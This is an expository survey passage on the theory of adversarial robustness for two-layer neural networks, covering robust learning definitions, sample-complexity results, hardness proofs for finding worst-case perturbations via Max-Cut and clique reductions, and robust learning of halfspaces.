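# Robust learning of two-layer neural networks under adversarial perturbations: tractable cases and lower bounds

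## Two-layer networks, perturbations and robust learning

A two-layer neural network passes its input through a layer of simple units and then takes a weighted sum of their outputs. It is the smallest kind of neural network that can separate inputs with more than one straight boundary, so theorists often study it first. As with the large networks used in practice, a carefully chosen change to the input can flip its answer, even if a person would hardly notice the change. Szegedy and colleagues described this effect for image classifiers in 2013 and named such inputs adversarial examples.

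The effect raises two algorithmic problems. The first is to take a trained network and an input, and either find a small change to the input that flips the network's answer or prove that no such change exists. The second is to learn a network from labelled examples so that small changes to its inputs do not flip its answers. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. There is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm solves either problem for all two-layer networks. Efficient algorithms do exist for many restricted families of networks and data, and much of the theory is about identifying those families.

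### The network and the ball around an input

Let x be an input with d coordinates. A two-layer network with k hidden units computes

f(x) = v_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + v_k σ(w_k·x + b_k) + c.

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum w_j·x of the coordinates, adds a constant b_j and applies a fixed function σ. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) has σ(t) = max(0, t). A threshold unit has σ(t) = 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, and a quadratic unit has σ(t) = t². The sign of f(x) classifies an input as +1 or −1, with zero counting as positive. A single ReLU or threshold unit gives a halfspace, the classifier sgn(w·x + b), whose boundary is one flat surface. Quadratic units give a degree-2 polynomial threshold function, the sign of a quadratic polynomial.

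An adversary may replace an input x by x + z, where z lies in a ball of radius δ. In the ℓ∞ norm, this means that no coordinate changes by more than δ, which for an image limits the change to each pixel. In the ℓ2 norm, it means that the Euclidean length of z is at most δ. The same δ allows much larger perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm, because the ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners are at Euclidean distance δ√d from its center, where d is the number of coordinates. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, this distance is 28δ.

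A network with two inputs and two ReLU units shows how this works:

f(x) = σ(x1 + x2) + σ(−x1 − x2) − 1 = |x1 + x2| − 1.

The network answers −1 on the strip between the lines x1 + x2 = −1 and x1 + x2 = 1, and +1 outside. At x = (0.3, 0.3) the value is −0.4. To flip the sign, the adversary has to raise x1 + x2 by 0.4 or lower it by 1.6, which requires a larger perturbation. Within an ℓ∞ ball the sum can rise by at most 2δ, so the sign flips once δ passes 0.2. Within an ℓ2 ball it can rise by at most √2·δ, so the sign flips once δ passes about 0.283. Both balls first touch the boundary at (0.5, 0.5). The search was easy because there were only two cases to check, one for each unit that can be active. With k ReLU units there can be up to 2^k patterns of active units, and checking each one soon becomes infeasible.

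The robust error of a classifier at radius δ is the probability that some point within distance δ of a random example receives an answer different from the example's label. Suppose that inputs are uniform on the square with corners (±1, ±1) and that the network above supplies the labels, so its ordinary error is zero. Its robust error at ℓ∞ radius δ is the probability that |x1 + x2| lies within 2δ of 1, which equals 2δ for every δ up to 0.5. At δ = 0.2, an adversary can change the network's answer on 40% of inputs. When the labels are the network's own, robust error is the probability that an input lies within distance δ of the decision boundary, which is called the boundary volume in the analysis of threshold units.

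Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the definition above "constant in the ball", because it requires the classifier to give every point in the ball the label of x. They prefer "exact in the ball", which compares the classifier's output at the perturbed point with the true label of that point. Under this definition, the strip network has zero robust error because it generates the true labels.

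When robust error is measured against the true label of the perturbed input, the training data may not be enough to learn robustly. Suppose the first two bits of every input string agree, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. No sample distinguishes the two rules, but flipping one of these bits makes them disagree, so any learner has robust error of at least 1/2 for one of them. For bit strings with arbitrary distributions, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that polynomially many examples never suffice, except for trivial classes of at most two functions that differ everywhere. Algorithms for networks generally use the constant-in-the-ball definition, which a learner can evaluate from the labels in its training data.

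### Attacking a network and learning one

For a given network f and an input x with answer y, the adversary tries to maximize −y·f(x + z) over perturbations z in the ball. An attack succeeds if this value is positive, and none exists if the maximum is negative. Exact maximization is often too hard, so *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) relaxes the radius. Its optimizer must achieve at least the value of the best z within radius δ, but may use a z within the larger radius γδ, for some factor γ ≥ 1. This optimizer yields an attack-or-certify algorithm, which either finds an adversarial example within γδ or proves that none exists within δ. With γ = 2, the algorithm must certify the point (0.3, 0.3) in the example when δ is below 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and must attack it when δ exceeds 0.2. For δ between these values, either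 output is correct.

A learner must choose a network using only N labelled examples. The standard method is robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which picks the network in the class with the fewest training examples that some perturbation could make it misclassify. Counting those examples for even one candidate network requires solving the adversary's problem N times, so robust learning algorithms usually include an attack as a subroutine. Adversarial training, the main practical defence, approximates robust ERM by generating perturbed examples during training. Awasthi and colleagues use their attack-or-certify algorithm inside a learner with a proof of correctness.

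Learning can be easy even when a particular network is hard to attack, because the learner may choose a different network. Awasthi and colleagues give the extreme example of data that sits at a single point, where a constant classifier is perfectly robust. A proof that learning is hard must therefore supply training data that rule out such easy solutions.

### What a robust learner promises

Guarantees for learners differ in what they assume about the data and in what the learner may output. Data are robustly realizable if some classifier in the class has robust error zero at radius δ. The strip network would satisfy this condition only if no example lay within δ of either line. In the agnostic setting, realizability is not assumed, and the learner's robust error must be within ε of the lowest that any classifier in the class achieves. A proper learner must output a classifier from the class,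 such as a two-layer network with k units, while an improper learner may output anything, such as a majority vote over several networks.

Awasthi and colleagues combine the realizable and proper requirements with the loss in radius in one definition. An algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns a class if, for every ε, δ and η above zero, it draws a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/η and the size of the class (its VC dimension, explained below) and meets the following condition. Whenever the class contains a classifier with robust error zero at radius δ, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and outputs, with probability at least 1 − η, a member of the class with robust error at most ε at radius δ/γ. The radius shrinks by a factor of γ, so there is no loss when γ = 1. Awasthi and colleagues state the definition for polynomial threshold functions, but it makes sense for any class.

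"Robust learning" has several meanings in the literature, and a paper's title doesn't always show which one is intended. Here the training data are clean, and the adversary perturbs only the inputs given to the trained classifier. Security researchers call this an evasion attack. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data instead. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, explicitly warn against confusing the two. The term is also used in robust statistics, which seeks estimates that remain accurate when the sample is corrupted. When *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) cites a hardness result for "robustly learning halfspaces", the difficulty comes from wrong labels, not perturbed test inputs.

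### Data is not the obstacle

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why classifiers are so easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too many examples, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. They argue that a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. If one of M candidate classifiers is robust, robust ERM can find a good one from about (log M)/ε examples, ignoring running time.

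Networks form an infinite class, so M can't measure its size. The usual measure is the VC dimension V, the largest number of points on which the classifiers in the class produce every possible pattern of labels. For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) gives an upper bound of order W·L·log W. A two-layer network has k(d + 2) + 1 parameters, so V is at most of order kd·log(kd). In ordinary learning from realizable data, on the order of V/ε examples suffice, up to a logarithmic factor, and the learner can choose any classifier in the class that fits them.

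Proper learners, which must output a classifier from the class, can fail at robust learning even when the VC dimension is 1. Montasser and colleagues take a set of points whose perturbation balls do not overlap, and build classifiers that answer +1 everywhere except at a few isolated holes inside some of the balls. No two classifiers share a hole, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. A single hole in a ball makes the classifier non-robust at the ball's centre. Any classifier a proper learner picks has holes, and the learner cannot tell from a small sample which balls future examples will come from. For every sample size there is a class of this kind, with a perfectly robust member, on which every proper learner has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining these classes gives a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn from any number of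 examples. A majority vote over three of the classifiers with disjoint holes would be robust, since at most one of them is wrong at any point in a ball, but the vote is not a member of the class.

The construction is artificial and does not show that two-layer networks behave this way, but it explains why the general positive theorem concerns improper learners. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC dimension V is robustly learnable, for any perturbation sets, by a vote over classifiers from the class. In the realizable case their learner needs about V·V\*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here V\* is the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of points and classifiers and can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1.

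Two papers of 2026 removed the exponential factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and independently Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reach the following rate for robustly realizable data:

N = O((V + log(1/η))/ε).

For agnostic data, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the same expression with ε² in place of ε, whereas Montasser's bound has an extra squared logarithm. These rates match those of ordinary learning up to constants, and they hold at the full radius. An improper learner therefore does not need the factor γ to reduce the sample size, and any need for it must be computational.

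Both learners use bagging, which here means running robust ERM on many random parts of the sample and taking a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case goes roughly as follows. Let each part include each example with probability 1/2. Suppose that, for some example i, the vote of the classifiers trained without i is wrong at a perturbation z_i of that example. Then at least half of the parts that omit i yield a classifier that errs at z_i. Every part that contains i yields a classifier that is correct there, so an error at z_i implies that the part omitted i.

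Suppose this happens for q of the N examples. By counting, at least one-sixteenth of the parts each produce q/5 or more of these errors. A fixed pattern with that many errors can arise only from parts that omit every example in error, and these make up at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all parts. A class of VC dimension V can produce only about (eq/V)^V different patterns on q points, so these patterns can account for one-sixteenth of the parts only if q is at most 60V. Leaving out one example at a time therefore produces at most 60V mistakes, however large N is, and averaging over samples of different sizes gives the stated rate.

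Robust learning can still require more examples than ordinary learning on particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues on two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least on the order of √d/log d. The gap is only polynomial in d. It does not conflict with the 2026 rates, which concern the worst distribution, where ordinary learning also needs many examples.

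These results do not give an efficient algorithm for networks. Each voter is the output of robust ERM, which both papers treat as a black box. For a two-layer network, robust ERM would have to fit all the weights to the training data while accounting for the worst perturbation of every example, and no polynomial-time method does this in general. Montasser shows that if robust ERM is efficient for a class, then so is robust learning from realizable data. The number of calls is of order V\* + log(1/η), and for some classes Montasser proves that fewer than V\* calls cannot work, however many examples the learner has. For networks of threshold units, V\* is only polynomial in V, so the number of calls is manageable and the computational difficulty is entirely in carrying out each call.

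### Three kinds of evidence that a problem is hard

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The hardness proof translates a known hard problem, such as the satisfiability of logical formulas (3-SAT), into networks and inputs, so it concerns the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) cautions that its own hardness theorem does not predict how long verification takes on trained networks and does not rule out fast algorithms when, for instance, the input dimension is fixed. Some finer running-time bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that this hypothesis has been refuted.

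A statistical query (SQ) lower bound applies to learners that choose a function of an example and its label and receive the function's average over the data, up to a small error, instead of seeing individual examples. The bound needs no unproved assumption and covers gradient descent, but algorithms outside the model can do better. For example, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a signal-recovery problem in p dimensions where SQ algorithms need at least about p³ samples and a spectral method needs about p². Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn use an SQ lower bound to show that a task can take exponentially many queries to learn robustly, even though it is easy to learn without the robustness requirement and polynomially many examples are enough to learn it robustly.

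A cryptographic lower bound shows that a fast learner would break a code that cryptographers believe is secure. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the learner must distinguish random strings from the output of a generator built on two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can do this, but an efficient learner without them does little better than guessing. An extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning trivial, but robust learning remains hard because the adversary can alter that coordinate.

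Such tasks may be rare outside cryptography. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, prove a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, then the task yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of encryption. They would be surprised if image classification yielded one, which gives them reason to hope that natural tasks have efficient robust learners not yet found. Their converse assumes a strong form of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner, so a natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding a one-way function.

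## Finding the worst perturbation exactly

The adversary's search for the largest value of −y·f(x + z) has the same form whether the answer y at x is −1 or +1: maximize

g(z) = v_1 σ(w_1·(x + z) + b_1) + … + v_k σ(w_k·(x + z) + b_k) + c

over the ball of radius δ. For a flip from +1, the v_j and c here are the network's own output weights and constant with their signs reversed. When the hidden units are ReLUs, the signs of the v_j largely decide how hard the search is.

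### Output weights of one sign

The output of a ReLU unit is a convex function of z, because it stays flat and then rises. If every v_j is at most 0, g is therefore concave. A concave function has no misleading local maxima, and convex programming finds its maximum over a ball in polynomial time. In the ℓ∞ norm a linear program is enough. Besides z, it has one variable t_j for each unit:

maximize v_1 t_1 + … + v_k t_k + c

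subject to t_j ≥ 0, t_j ≥ w_j·(x + z) + b_j and −δ ≤ z_i ≤ δ.

Because the v_j are negative, maximizing pushes each t_j down to the larger of its two lower bounds, which is exactly the unit's output.

If every v_j is at least 0, the same program fails because the t_j can grow without limit. In this case g is convex, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners. The ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to δ, has only 2d, so the adversary can try them all. The ℓ2 ball has no corners, so every point on its surface is a candidate.

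Both cases can occur in a single network. The strip network |x1 + x2| − 1 has two units, each with output weight +1. At a point outside the strip, the adversary has to lower f, which is a linear program. At a point inside the strip, the adversary has to raise f, which means checking every corner of the perturbation box. This example has only four corners, but a 784-pixel image would require checking 2^784. So when all the output weights of a network have the same sign, an efficient algorithm can certify inputs against one kind of flip but not, in general, against the other.

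### Cuts in a graph

The hard direction can be shown to be NP-hard by a short derivation from Max-Cut. A cut of a graph splits its vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Finding the largest cut is NP-hard. Give each of the d vertices a coordinate z_i, and let

g(z) = Σ |z_i − z_j| = Σ (σ(z_i − z_j) + σ(z_j − z_i)),

where the sums run over the edges. This is a ReLU network with two hidden units per edge and every output weight equal to +1. Its maximum over the box of radius δ lies at a corner, where each z_i is δ or −δ. An edge contributes 2δ there if its two ends have opposite signs, and nothing otherwise. The maximum is therefore 2δ times the size of the largest cut. In a triangle the largest cut has two edges, so the maximum is 4δ, reached for example at (δ, δ, −δ).

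To turn this into a question about adversarial examples, let f(z) = g(z) − (2s − 1)δ for a target cut size s ≥ 1. The network classifies the origin as −1, and some perturbation within δ makes f positive exactly when the graph has a cut of at least s edges. For the triangle, the maximum of f is δ when s = 2 and −δ when s = 3. An efficient exact search would therefore solve Max-Cut efficiently, even though each hidden unit depends on only two inputs and all its weights are 1 or −1.

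Allowing some loss in the radius helps because g(tz) = t·g(z) for every t ≥ 0. Goemans and Williamson's 1995 algorithm computes an upper bound U on the largest cut and finds a cut with at least αU edges, where α is about 0.8786. If 2δU is at most (2s − 1)δ, no adversarial example exists within δ. Otherwise, the cut corresponds to a corner of the larger box of radius δ/α, and this corner is an adversarial example because g there is at least 2(δ/α)·αU = 2δU, which exceeds (2s − 1)δ. This gives an attack-or-certify algorithm for these networks with radius loss factor γ = 1/α, or about 1.138.

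The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the hardness of approximately satisfying certain systems of constraints, determines whether an efficient algorithm can achieve a smaller factor. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that if the conjecture holds, then for every ρ above α it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs with a cut of s edges from those in which every cut has fewer than ρs edges. The conjecture was open until October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Given this proof, no efficient algorithm can achieve a smaller factor unless P = NP.

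Suppose an attack-or-certify algorithm had γ below 1/α, and choose ρ between α and 1/γ. If a graph has a cut of s edges, the algorithm must output an attack. If every cut has fewer than ρs edges, g stays below 2γρsδ on the box of radius γδ. Since γρ < 1, this is below the threshold for large s, so the algorithm must output a certificate. Its output would therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph. Håstad's older hardness theorem for Max-Cut does not use the conjecture, but it rules out only factors below 17/16, or about 1.06.

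### Output weights of both signs

Most networks have output weights of both signs, and the hardness proofs for them are older. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by encoding 3-SAT formulas as networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. One gap concerned a gadget meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. It computes σ(ε − x) + σ(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. At x = 1/2 the result is 0, so the gadget accepts an input that is close to neither 0 nor 1.

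The repaired proof also works for a single hidden layer and one output. For a formula with d variables, Sälzer and Lange use the network

Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ σ(1 − (sum of the clause's three literals)),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. A literal is x_i or, if negated, 1 − x_i. The inputs range over the box from 0 to 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around its centre. The first sum reaches d/2 only if every x_i is 0 or 1, and the second is then zero only if every clause contains a true literal. So the maximum is d/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

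With both signs available, the cut network becomes hard in a stronger sense. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, give each edge a positive or negative whole-number weight u_ij and ask whether

f(z) = Σ u_ij |z_i − z_j|

is positive anywhere. It is if some cut has positive total weight, since a corner point for that cut gives a positive value. For the converse, take a point z with f(z) > 0 and slide a threshold t along the number line, splitting the vertices into those with z_i above t and those below. The edge between i and j is cut for a stretch of thresholds of length |z_i − z_j|. Therefore f(z) is the integral over t of the weights of these cuts, and at least one of them must be positive. Finding a cut of positive weight is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network is ever positive.

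That question concerns all of space, whereas an adversary searches only a ball. For a network without biases, the answer is the same in both cases because f(tz) = t·f(z) for t > 0, so if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese, Grillo and Skutella shift the origin to any chosen input x by setting the biases to b_j = −w_j·x. The problem is therefore also hard on balls of every radius and in every norm.

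It also follows that the general problem stays intractable however large a loss in radius we allow. Subtracting δ from the signed cut network makes it classify the origin as −1. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, and the corresponding corner of the box of radius δ has value at least 2δ − δ = δ. If no cut has positive weight, the network is at most −δ everywhere. An attack-or-certify algorithm with any finite γ would have to attack in the first case and certify in the second. The factor of 1.138 thus depends on the output weights having one sign.

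Weng and colleagues proved a related result for deep networks in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate to within a factor of 0.99 ln n the size of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that flips the answer, where n is the number of neurons. The signed cut network rules out larger approximation factors, and it needs only one hidden layer. When there is no positive cut, the nearest adversarial example is infinitely far away. The hardness result doesn't depend on the distance being infinite, because adding a unit σ(z_1 − R) with output weight 1 makes it finite without changing anything within distance R, and R can be exponentially large.

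Since a larger radius does not help, one can instead relax the weights. Let f = P − N be a network where P and N are sums of terms |w·z|. Each sum corresponds to a zonotope, a polytope formed by adding line segments, and f is nonpositive everywhere if and only if the zonotope of P lies inside that of N. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for this containment problem. The algorithm either finds a point of the inner zonotope outside the outer one, which yields an input where f is positive, or reports that P is at most of order √(d/log d) times N everywhere. This factor is the best known, but it is provably optimal only for algorithms whose sole access to the outer body is testing whether a given point lies in it. An algorithm that uses the weights of N directly might do better.

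### One linear program per activation pattern

Exact search is still feasible when the network has few hidden units or few inputs. When the set of active units is fixed, the network is a linear function of z plus a constant, and the perturbations that produce this activation pattern form a polytope. One linear program finds the best perturbation for the pattern within the ℓ∞ ball, and the largest result over all patterns is the exact maximum. For an ℓ2 ball, each linear program becomes a convex program.

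At most 2^k patterns can occur, but often far fewer do, because each unit switches on at a hyperplane and k hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into only O(k^d) regions. With 2 inputs and 100 hidden units, there are at most 5,051 regions, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) conceivable patterns. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list the regions and solve a linear program for each. The total running time is k^d multiplied by a polynomial. For deeper networks, the exponent is d times the number of hidden layers.

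The count 2^k can also be reduced to 2^p, where p is the number of units with positive v_j, because only those units require a choice. For such a unit, v_j σ(t) is the larger of v_j t and 0. Fixing one of these two expressions for each of the p units, and leaving the other units unchanged, gives a concave objective that a linear program can maximize. A choice that doesn't match the true activation can only lower the value, so the best of the 2^p results is exact. When p = 0, this is the single linear program for output weights of one sign. The search takes polynomial time as long as p grows no faster than log d.

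Practical solvers try to avoid checking most of the cases. The Reluplex solver of Katz and colleagues extends the simplex method for linear programming. It allows temporary violations of a ReLU constraint and splits into the active and inactive cases only when repairs keep failing, though its worst-case running time is still exponential. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU units. Earlier specialized tools had handled only very small networks, such as one hidden layer with 10 to 20 units.

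### Few inputs and many hidden units

The running time k^d is polynomial for each fixed d, but with 1,000 hidden units, each additional input multiplies it by 1,000. A better algorithm would take time F(d) times a polynomial in the size of the network, with an exponent that does not depend on d. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network is ever positive is W[1]-hard in d, which is the standard evidence that no such algorithm exists.

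The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have d colours contains a clique, a set of mutually adjacent vertices, with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each vertex has a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same label sum. Setting x_i to a vertex's label selects that vertex for colour i. For n vertices, labels up to about n³ are enough.

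The network is a sum of spikes, each built from three ReLU units:

8σ(t + 1/8) − 16σ(t) + 8σ(t − 1/8).

This function equals 1 at t = 0 and falls to 0 at distance 1/8. Every vertex of colour i contributes a spike in x_i, centred at its label. Every edge between colours i and j contributes a spike in x_i + x_j, twice as wide and centred at the sum of its endpoints' labels. At any point, at most one spike per colour and one per pair of colours can be nonzero, so the total is at most T = d + d(d − 1)/2.

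If the graph has the clique, the network takes the value T at the labels of the clique's vertices. If the value at some point exceeds T − 1, then every colour and every pair of colours contributes a positive amount. Each x_i must then lie within 1/8 of some vertex's label, which selects that vertex, so each x_i + x_j lies within 1/4 of the sum of the two selected labels. Because these sums are distinct whole numbers, the only edge spike that can be nonzero is the one for an edge between the two selected vertices. The selected vertices are therefore all adjacent to each other and form a clique. So without a clique, the network's value never exceeds T − 1.

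For example, suppose the first of two colours has labels 1 and 2, the second has labels 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 8. At (2, 8), both vertex spikes and the edge spike are at full height, so the value is 3. At (1, 8), the value is only 2, because no edge joins labels that sum to 9.

Subtracting T − 1 gives a network whose maximum is 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't. Approximating the maximum of a two-layer network over a box within any factor is therefore NP-hard, and also W[1]-hard in d. Froese and colleagues then remove the biases by adding an input y. They multiply the hidden units' biases by y and the output constant by |y|. The three slopes of a spike sum to zero (8 − 16 + 8), so the new network takes the same value at (x, 1) and (−x, −1) and is zero wherever y = 0. The new network is positive somewhere exactly when the original is, and the hardness again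 extends to balls of any size.

Restricting the network to small or sparse weights is unlikely to make the search easy, because the construction already uses weights that are at most polynomially large and connects each hidden unit to at most two inputs, or three after the biases are removed. Froese and colleagues also argued that the exponent d in the running time k^d is essentially optimal. That argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026, so it no longer supports the claim. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

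The negative weight in each spike matters because if all the v_j are positive, evaluating g at the 2^d corners solves the ℓ∞ search, which is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d. The ℓ2 search is hard even for networks with positive output weights and no biases. For these networks, the maximum of g over the ℓ2 ball around the origin is δ times the length of the longest vector obtained by summing some of the vectors v_j w_j. Froese and colleagues cite several independent proofs from 2026 that finding this longest sum is W[1]-hard in d.

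An approximate answer is easier to compute. Froese and colleagues replace the k vectors with about d·log d/ε² others, which changes the maximum by a factor of at most 1 + ε, and then enumerate using the new vectors. The running time is a function of d and ε plus a polynomial in k. Because these networks satisfy g(tz) = t·g(z), an error of a factor of 1 + ε in the maximum leads to an error of only the same factor in the radius.

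### Lipschitz constants of convex networks

Computing a Lipschitz constant once for the whole network can replace a separate search at each input. The L_p-Lipschitz constant L of f is the largest change in f per unit of perturbation in the ℓp norm. If |f(x)| is greater than δL, no perturbation within δ flips the answer at x. Froese and colleagues prove that computing L for general two-layer ReLU networks is NP-hard and W[1]-hard in d for every p, including p = ∞.

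They find tractable cases among input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, so that f is a convex function of the input. For such networks of any depth, they compute the L1-Lipschitz constant in polynomial time and the L∞-Lipschitz constant in time 2^d times a polynomial. With two layers there is a simple formula. A convex function is steepest far out along a line, where the biases no longer matter, and its slope in direction s tends to

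v_1 σ(w_1·s) + … + v_k σ(w_k·s).

The L1 constant is the largest of these values when s runs over the 2d directions along the coordinate axes. For the L∞ constant, s runs over the 2^d vectors whose entries are each 1 or −1.

For the strip network, the L1 constant is 1 and the L∞ constant is 2. At (0.3, 0.3), where f = −0.4, the L∞ constant certifies every ℓ∞ radius below 0.4/2 = 0.2, which is the exact distance at which the answer flips. On larger networks, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one, because the steepest part of f may be far from x. The factor 2^d is also hard to avoid, since the L∞ constant of the cut network is twice the size of the largest cut. An L1 constant gives some protection against ℓ∞ perturbations, but the guaranteed radius is smaller by a factor of d, because a perturbation that changes every coordinate by δ has ℓ1 length dδ.

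## One hidden unit: halfspaces

With a single hidden unit, the adversary does not need to search. A perturbation z changes the value w·x + b of a halfspace by w·z, and the largest change within an ℓp ball of radius δ is δ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The quantity ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of w. It equals the sum of the |w_i| for ℓ∞ perturbations, the Euclidean length of w for ℓ2 and the largest |w_i| for ℓ1. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore

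|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

For w = (3, 4) and an input x with w·x + b = 3.5, the ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 3.5/7 = 0.5, and the adversary reaches the boundary by subtracting 0.5 from both coordinates. The ℓ2 distance is 3.5/5 = 0.7, along the perturbation (−0.42, −0.56). The ℓ1 distance is 3.5/4 = 0.875, and the adversary reaches the boundary by changing only the second coordinate. Small weights matter most in the ℓ∞ norm because the adversary can change every coordinate by the full amount.

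The margin of a labelled example (x, y) is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, which is its distance to the boundary, negated if the halfspace misclassifies it. Apart from ties, an adversary with radius δ succeeds exactly when the margin is at most δ. So the robust error of a halfspace is its margin error, the probability that a random example has margin at most δ. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, use this equivalence to apply decades of work on learning with margins to robust learning.

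### Data that some halfspace fits robustly

For robustly realizable data, a learner only has to find w and b that satisfy

y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 + δ‖w‖_q for every training example i.

The constant can be set to 1 without loss of generality, because multiplying w and b by a large number leaves the classifier unchanged. Every norm is a convex function, so the solutions form a convex set, and convex programming finds a solution in polynomial time. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, adding a few variables turns the constraints into a linear program. For ℓ2, maximizing the margin instead of fixing it at δ gives the classical support vector machine.

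The learner is proper and works with no loss in the radius (γ = 1). Taking the worst case over a norm ball does not raise the VC dimension of halfspaces above d + 1, so on the order of (d + log(1/η))/ε² examples suffice for robust error ε with probability 1 − η. By contrast, no proper learner can robustly learn the artificial class, even though its VC dimension is only 1.

Some natural perturbations, such as small rotations of an image, do not form a norm ball or even a convex set. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that this makes little difference for halfspaces, because a halfspace that correctly classifies every perturbation of an example also correctly classifies every point in their convex hull. The learner therefore needs only a separation oracle for the hull, which takes a point and either confirms that it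 lies in the hull or returns a hyperplane separating it from the hull.

Their algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which finds a point in a convex set when given a hyperplane that separates each wrong guess from the set. An outer run searches for w (with b = 0 for simplicity), and an inner run searches for a perturbation of x_i that the current halfspace misclassifies. Suppose the inner run finds a perturbed input z with y_i(w·z) ≤ 0. Every robust solution w′ has y_i(w′·z) > 0, so z defines a hyperplane that separates w from the robust solutions, and the outer run uses it to continue the search. The total time is polynomial in N, d and the number of bits in the data and the solution.

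An efficient oracle is also nearly necessary. Montasser and colleagues prove that a fast method for deciding whether a halfspace is robust at an example would yield an approximate separation oracle for the perturbation set. Robust ERM has to evaluate robustness, but a learner that never does so might not need such an oracle.

The same algorithm learns halfspaces over computed features φ(x), provided that an oracle exists for the convex hull of the perturbed inputs' features. With all products x_i x_j as features, these halfspaces are degree-2 polynomial threshold functions. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved that learning those robustly against ℓ∞ perturbations is hard even for realizable data, so in that case no efficient oracle can exist unless NP = RP. (RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with one-sided error.)

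### Random label noise

Suppose that a robust halfspace w\* generates the labels, but each label then flips independently with probability β < 1/2. The convex program above now usually has no solution, and choosing the halfspace with the fewest violated constraints is no longer a convex problem. Montasser and colleagues instead minimize the average of a convex penalty. From here on, b = 0, the inputs lie in the unit ℓp ball, and ρ is the perturbation radius on this scale, so ρ is also the margin that w\* achieves. For a halfspace with ‖w‖_q ≤ 1 and s = y(w·x), the penalty is

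(1 − λ)(1 − s/ρ) if s ≤ ρ, and λ(1 − s/ρ) if s > ρ,

with λ set just above β.

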